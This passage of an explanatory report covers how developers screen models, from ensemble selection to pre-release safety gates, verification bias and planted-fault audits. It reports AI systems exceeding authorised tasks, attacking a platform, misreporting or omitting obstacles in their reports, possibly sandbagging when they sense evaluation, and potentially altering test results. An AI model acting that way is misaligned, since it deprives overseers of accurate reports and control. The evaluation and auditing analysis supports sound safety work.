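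*Screen Before You Add* (Mambelli, Rozza and Motta, 2026) applies this idea to ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. The aim is to decide whether a new model would improve the ensemble enough to be worth including. A model's own score can't settle this, because a weak model may correct mistakes that the others share, while a strong one may duplicate what they already get right. In the paper's tests, the small language model OLMo 3 was right slightly less often than Phi-4 Mini (70.1% versus 71.2%). But adding OLMo 3 to an ensemble of seven other models improved it on five of 15 tasks, while adding Phi-4 Mini to such an ensemble improved it on only two.

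The researchers recorded every candidate's answers to all the screening questions, then replayed the test, revealing the answers a few at a time. After each batch, they assumed the most favourable answers to the remaining questions and recalculated the best weights for the models. If the ensemble's loss still couldn't fall by 1%, they rejected the candidate. On two sets of tests with language models, this avoided 21% to 23% of the questions, and every decision matched the one from the full test.

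This rule is cautious because it keeps testing candidates that could pass only with extremely good luck. In the 100-question example, a model that got 20 of the first 50 right could still pass by getting 40 of the other 50, so the developer would have to continue. Mambelli and colleagues also tried a rule that uses the answers already seen to predict plausible remaining answers, and rejects a candidate if its estimated chance of success falls below 5%. It saved about 37% of the questions on the language-model tests and changed less than 1% of decisions. On 35 tasks that involved predicting numbers, it saved 63% of the work, but only 92.7% of decisions matched those of the full test.

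The full test itself was a larger source of error. Mambelli and colleagues checked its decisions against questions they had not used for screening. The two agreed in 83% to 85% of cases for language models and 89% for the numerical tasks. The disagreements include both useful candidates that the test rejected and useless ones that it accepted, so these figures don't give a washout share. But they suggest that, for the language models, stopping early did much less harm than relying on only 192 questions per task.

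### From small models to frontier systems

Frontier developers are unlikely to repeat these experiments at full size, because they would have to train dozens of their most expensive models and use only one. The largest models that Magnusson and colleagues trained took about 7 × 10²⁰ calculations each, and the most advanced models take many thousands of times more. No one knows whether 80% of pairs would stay in the right order over such a gap. Going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters increased the computing about 44-fold, and developers may have to choose a frontier model's training data from experiments that use less than 1/44 of its computing.

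A developer with complete results at several sizes could measure how quickly predictions become less accurate as the gap in computing widens. It could check how well the results at each size predict those at 10 times and 100 times the computing, then estimate the accuracy at 1,000 times. That estimate would itself be an extrapolation, but it would at least use the developer's own models and data.

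Small models lack some abilities, so candidates can't be compared on those abilities at a small size. If every candidate scores at chance on difficult mathematics, the early test ranks them by luck. Scoring models by the probability they give the right answer solved this problem for programming but not for mathematics, so a developer can't assume that a finer measure will always work. The developer can first test the measure on models of intermediate size, some of which have the ability.

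Frontier candidates are also likely to be more alike than those in the experiments. Egele and colleagues included networks that did worse than a constant guess and were easy to remove. Choosing between two carefully designed training plans is closer to a case of range restriction, so early scores will probably predict later ones less well.

Post-training, in which developers train a language model further to follow instructions, solve problems and avoid harmful answers, is another source of disagreement between early and final rankings. Magnusson and colleagues tested their models before post-training. Suppose the correlation between small and large models' scores is 0.81, and the correlation between large models' scores before and after post-training is 0.8. If the small models' scores don't help predict the final scores once the large models' earlier scores are known, the correlation between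 the small models and the finished ones is about 0.65. The early test then orders 72% of pairs correctly instead of 80%, and 28% of the candidates in its lower half would finish in the upper half, instead of 20%.

The 0.8 in this calculation is an assumption, and the true figure probably depends on the task and the kind of post-training. It may not always be high, since adding worked examples to the prompt moved two models' scores sharply in opposite directions on the brain-scan benchmark. Magnusson and colleagues have released their models, so another team could measure the effect at 1 billion parameters without repeating the pretraining, which is the most expensive step. The team could give the same post-training to a model from each of the 25 collections and see how much the ranking changes.

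## Safety tests before release

A model with a low risk score on a safety test before release usually goes ahead without closer scrutiny, so developers can miss dangers that closer testing would have found. How often this happens depends on which models get the closer tests, and the published rules of leading developers largely leave that choice to the developers themselves.

### Which models get the closer tests

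OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research to a dangerous degree. It aims to prevent severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has a High threshold and a more serious Critical one. Testing follows this order:

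1. Every model that the framework covers takes a set of automated tests. For each test, OpenAI decides in advance on an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical.
2. Staff send the scores, with notes on anything unusual, to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's leaders.
3. The group concludes that the model has crossed a capability threshold, concludes that it hasn't, or asks for a "deep dive". A deep dive can include experts who try to misuse the model, outside evaluators and laboratory studies.

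If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend no further action. It can still ask for a deep dive but doesn't have to. The framework also mentions periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, but gives no schedule or rule for choosing the models. Some models don't reach the first step, because although the framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, it covers a minor update or a smaller copy only if its abilities have grown unexpectedly.

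In August 2026, the month before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had preliminary results strong enough that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then ran more evaluations and concluded that the model did meet the threshold, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. It might not have run those evaluations on a model with low preliminary scores.

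Google follows a similar order. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. The assessment centres on "early warning evaluations", which measure how close the model is to a critical capability level, the point at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Google also sets alert thresholds to warn it if a model might reach that level before the next assessment. When a model sets off an alert, Google analyses the risk more closely and brings in internal and external experts as needed.

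An alert threshold well below the critical level sends more harmless models to the experts but lets fewer dangerous ones through. Google can move the threshold if a model sets off an alert and turns out to be far from the critical level. Later versions of a model get lighter checks at first, based on factors such as size, origin and general benchmark scores. They go through the full assessment again only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

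Neither framework requires the closer test for a model below the first threshold. Google provides for further analysis, including external evaluations and monitoring after release, but only "as appropriate".

OpenAI's framework may soon change, since the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, OpenAI argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results), and said it was working on a framework for this. So far, the order of testing seems to be the same. OpenAI's November 2026 account of a newer model, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, divides the tests of AI research ability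 into an "Initial Stage" and a "Secondary Stage". In an initial test, the model looks for the cause of a failed experiment, and in a secondary one, it tries to reduce the time needed to train a small language model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. It also treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model could do. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a lower bound can't by itself show that a model is below the threshold.

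### Checking mostly the models that look dangerous

Suppose a developer has 100 checkpoints and an automated test flags 30 of them. The developer examines all 30 in depth and finds that 12 are dangerous. It also picks 10 of the 70 unflagged checkpoints at random, examines them the same way, and finds that one is dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
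| Flagged | 12 | 18 | 0 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9 | 60 | 70 |

The sensitivity of a test is the share of dangerous cases that it flags. The developer did a deep dive on every flagged checkpoint and found 12 dangerous ones. It also did a deep dive on 10 of the 70 unflagged checkpoints and found one dangerous one, which suggests about seven among the 70. That makes about 19 dangerous checkpoints in all, of which the test caught 12, so its sensitivity is about 63%. Counting only the checkpoints with a deep dive would give 12 of 13, or 92%, which is too high because it leaves out most of the unflagged checkpoints.

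The 92% is an example of verification bias, which arises when mainly the cases that a test flags go on to a better test. Medical researchers face it whenever doctors order a biopsy for patients with a suspicious scan and send the rest home. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the usual correction in 1983. It weights the rate of danger in each group by the size of the group:

sensitivity = P(dangerous | flagged) × P(flagged) / [P(dangerous | flagged) × P(flagged) + P(dangerous | unflagged) × P(unflagged)]

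In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or 0.12/0.19, which gives the same 63%.

Verification bias also makes the test look worse at clearing harmless models. Of the 27 harmless checkpoints that had a deep dive, the test left 9 unflagged, or 33%. The same correction raises this to 63 of 81, or 78%.

The estimate is imprecise because the developer checked only 10 of the 70 checkpoints and found one dangerous. The 95% interval for the number of dangerous checkpoints among the 70 runs from 1 to 29, so the sensitivity could be anything from 29% to 92%. The uncorrected figure is 92%, the most favourable value in that range. If the developer had done 30 more deep dives, for a total of 40, and found four dangerous checkpoints, the best estimate would still be 63%, but the interval would narrow to between 48% and 75%.

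A developer that examines only flagged models in depth will always find that its automated test missed nothing, because any misses would be among the unflagged models. In the example, the apparent sensitivity would be 12 out of 12.

The correction assumes that, among checkpoints with the same test result, dangerous ones are as likely to be checked as safe ones. A random draw ensures this. If staff instead choose the 10 unflagged checkpoints that worry them most, multiplying by seven will probably overestimate the number of dangerous ones. The developer can still check some kinds of checkpoint at a higher rate if it weights each kind separately, as in a follow-up sample. Suppose 20 of the 70 scored just below the flagging threshold and 50 scored far below it. The developer checks five from each group at random and finds one dangerous checkpoint, in the first group. Because one in four of that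 group was checked, it counts as four. The test flagged 12 dangerous checkpoints, so its estimated sensitivity is 12 out of 16, or 75%.

The correction also assumes that the deep dive is always right. If deep dives miss the same fraction of dangerous checkpoints in the flagged and unflagged groups, the estimated sensitivity stays correct, although the estimated number of dangerous checkpoints is too low. A bigger worry is that the experts may miss dangers for the same reasons the automated test did. If the deep dive finds every dangerous flagged checkpoint but only half of the dangerous unflagged ones, then 14 unflagged checkpoints are actually dangerous, and the sensitivity is 12 out of 26, or 46%.

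### Models with a planted fault

A developer that already knows which models are faulty can measure how many a test misses without relying on a better test. Researchers create such models by training a known fault into them. They then give these models, ideally mixed with normal ones, to testers who don't know what the fault is, and count how many the testers catch. Airport security services use a similar method when they send fake weapons through scanners.

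*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether investigators could discover a hidden objective in a single model. The researchers trained the model to do whatever it believed would get a high rating from reward models, the software that scores a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could study its weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. One miss in four attempts is compatible with a miss rate of anywhere from about 1% to 81%, so the result is more useful as a sign that access matters than as an estimate of that rate.

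*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies a situation closer to a clearing gate, where a model gains by scoring low. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which sandbagged, or underperformed on purpose, under certain conditions. A second team couldn't reliably tell which ones did. Training the models briefly on a correct example of the task restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the normal models too, so a tester who treated every improvement as proof of sandbagging would wrongly flag some of them.

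*AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger collection of 56 models, each with a planted behaviour that it doesn't disclose when asked. There are 14 such behaviours, including deferring to users and opposing AI regulation. Models that learned the behaviour from made-up documents were easier to detect than those that learned it from examples of the behaviour. Further training to resist questioning made detection harder still.

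To show that its tests miss under 5% of a certain kind of planted fault, a developer needs to test 59 such faults and catch them all, by the same arithmetic as for a follow-up sample. The 56 models in *AuditBench* provide fewer than 56 independent trials, because on average four of them share each behaviour. If results for models with the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.9, the 56 models provide about as much evidence as 15 independent ones.

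Miss rates for planted faults may not apply to natural ones, since the *AuditBench* results show that the rate depends on how researchers plant the fault. A natural fault may appear in only one conversation in 100,000, or only when the model has a tool that the testers don't have. Researchers can also plant only the faults they have thought of, and the same people, or people with similar ideas, usually design the tests. These differences would make natural faults harder to catch. But planted faults can also be harder to catch than natural ones, because the team that built the sandbagging models was trying to defeat the testers, while a natural fault may come with no attempt to hide it.

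Tests with planted faults are more informative when testers miss one, because a miss shows a gap in their methods, at least for faults of that kind. Finding all the planted faults shows only that testers can find similar ones.

### Tests that lose their meaning

A test also becomes less informative once the developer has trained models to pass it. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 16 of them and no safe ones. If the developer discards the 16, it has 84 models left, of which 4 are dangerous, or about 5%. Now suppose the developer instead retrains the 16 until the test no longer flags them. If eight become safe and the other eight stay dangerous but no longer show what the test detects, the developer has 100 models, of which 12 are dangerous. The test flags none of the 12, although it flagged 80% of the dangerous models before the retraining.

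If staff keep changing a model until its safety scores improve, they are selecting for the score as well as for safety, even if they don't intend to. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some tests away from anyone who makes training decisions, much as the brain-scan team reserved a quarter of its images. A reserved test becomes a little less independent each time it leads to a change in training.

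A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it, in which case its score shows only how it behaves in tests. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Its biology results were also inconsistent. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own tests suggested very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while the evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements and another evaluator, SecureBio, found some gains and some losses.

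thezvi thinks the most likely explanation is that the model sensed it was being evaluated and held back. That would fit, but the evaluators set different tasks, and a model can improve at one task without improving at another. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give the model the same task with and without the signs of a test.

A model that recognises a test can score as either safer or more dangerous than it is. It might hide a dangerous ability, or take a reckless action because it believes nothing real is at stake. If models recognise the automated test and the deep dive equally well, giving more unflagged models the deep dive won't help much, because both tests will be wrong about the same models.

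### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It is one of the few removed models that the public has heard of.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the newspaper didn't name them. Mint reports that, besides exceeding its authorised tasks and misreporting its actions, the model sometimes relied on outside tools when that was unsafe. Without the evaluations' names or scores, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of the standard, or whether the previous model had met it easily.

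Two evaluations are also a weak guide to how a model would behave in use. The results for the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, depended heavily on the choice of test. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra* reports the results. AISI, the UK government's testing body, measured how often models carried out an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in a simulation. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports those figures.

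| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an unsanctioned simulated attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both tests measure whether a model stays within its limits, but they rank the two models in opposite orders. A gate based only on the first test would have removed the older model and kept the newer one, the reverse of a gate based only on the second. AISI ran its test without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the models may have detected that they were in a simulation, so its figures don't predict the rate of attacks in ordinary use either.

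OpenAI planned to find out what had caused the decline in GPT-6.1 Astra and keep refining the underlying model, which could help shape later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after holding back its predecessor. By then, it had paused training of its most capable systems, cut off their internet access and resumed training, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

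The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to passages quoted by thezvi. Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been milder this time, or OpenAI may have relied more on other protections. Infobae reports that before expanding the new model's internal use, OpenAI built a central system called Control Room that monitors models and can stop them.

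GPT-6.2 Astra's record can't show whether OpenAI was right to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because the two models and their safeguards differ. GPT-6.1 Astra has no record of its own because nobody outside OpenAI used it in ordinary work.

Further closed tests could still partly show how the removed models would have done later. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, with access to selected unreleased models and training checkpoints. Apollo will publish two reports, though OpenAI may ask it to leave out confidential information.

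That access could show whether a held-back model's faults appear in tests that OpenAI didn't design. But if OpenAI chooses the models, their results can't represent all the models it has held back or cleared. Letting the evaluators pick some of the models at random would solve this with little extra work. Publishing results for models that never reach users would also help. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site reports evaluation results for deployed models, so a shelved model may never appear there.

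### Which mistakes come to light

When a model passes its safety tests and then misbehaves, somebody may notice. Users quickly noticed the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to Mint, when an agent reached a public chatbot during a training run in September 2026, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Investigators can study such incidents and ask which test should have caught the problem.

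When safety tests wrongly block a model, there is no incident to study, so developers learn mostly from models that were wrongly released. An incident gives them a reason to make the tests stricter, but no similar event shows when the tests have become too strict.

A company knows that holding back a model costs it sales, even if it can't tell whether the release would have gone badly. This commercial pressure may keep safety tests from growing ever stricter, but it is just as strong when the company was right to hold the model back, so it isn't evidence that doing so was a mistake.

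Dangerous models that pass the tests can still go unnoticed. In the account of GPT-6.2 Astra that thezvi quotes, OpenAI describes how a model used for AI research could alter test results or mislead researchers about an experiment. Such work might look ordinary and cause no immediate harm, so the number of known incidents is only a minimum for the number of dangers the tests missed.

### Severe harm and the price of caution

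The usual defence of a strict safety gate is that wrongly removing a model costs some money and time, while wrongly releasing one could cost lives. This can be put as a simple comparison. Let C be the cost of holding a model back, H the harm that it might do, and p the chance that holding it back prevents that harm. Holding it back is worthwhile if

p × H > C

Suppose a two-month delay costs $1 billion in lost sales and lost benefits to users. If the possible harm is $200 billion, which would count as severe under OpenAI's definition, the delay is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.5%. If the worst realistic outcome is $2 billion in damage from agents that exceed their instructions, p has to be above 50%. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the decision therefore depends heavily on whether its faults could have led to a catastrophe or only to many smaller accidents, which the public evidence doesn't settle.

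The chance p includes only harm that the removal would prevent. If monitoring would catch nine out of ten dangerous actions in time, the chance that the model attempts one has to be ten times p, or 5% in the first case. A removal also prevents less harm if another company releases a similar model anyway. For this situation, OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and it must still protect users better than the competitor does.

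Caution has drawbacks besides delayed sales. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people can't proceed with their work until training runs meet the new requirements. Some drawbacks affect safety itself. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter limits on GPT-6.2 hinder some legitimate research into software flaws, according to Infobae. Defenders may therefore find and fix fewer flaws.

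If the possible harm is large enough, a gate can be justified even when nearly all the models it removes would have done no severe harm. At the 0.5% threshold, that is 199 of every 200. A low washout share is in that case no argument against the gate. The developer can't confirm the 0.5% figure by releasing removed models and watching what happens. Even if that were acceptable, showing that the chance of severe harm was below 0.5% would take about 600 releases without any.

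But the severity of the harm doesn't show that a test identifies the right models. In the example of the 100 checkpoints, the test flagged 30, of which 12 were dangerous. A random choice of 30 would have included about six dangerous ones. A test that did no better would impose the same delays and prevent only half as much harm, yet the argument from severity would apply to it equally well. The developer would also keep trusting it to clear the other 70.

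A developer can compare the screening's misses with its false alarms without releasing anything dangerous, by testing randomly chosen cleared models in depth and running closed tests on removed models. Both kinds of test take time, but in-depth tests of cleared models can also prevent harm, because the developer can still stop a danger found before release. The possibility of severe harm is a good reason not to release a suspect model as an experiment, but it makes these tests more valuable.
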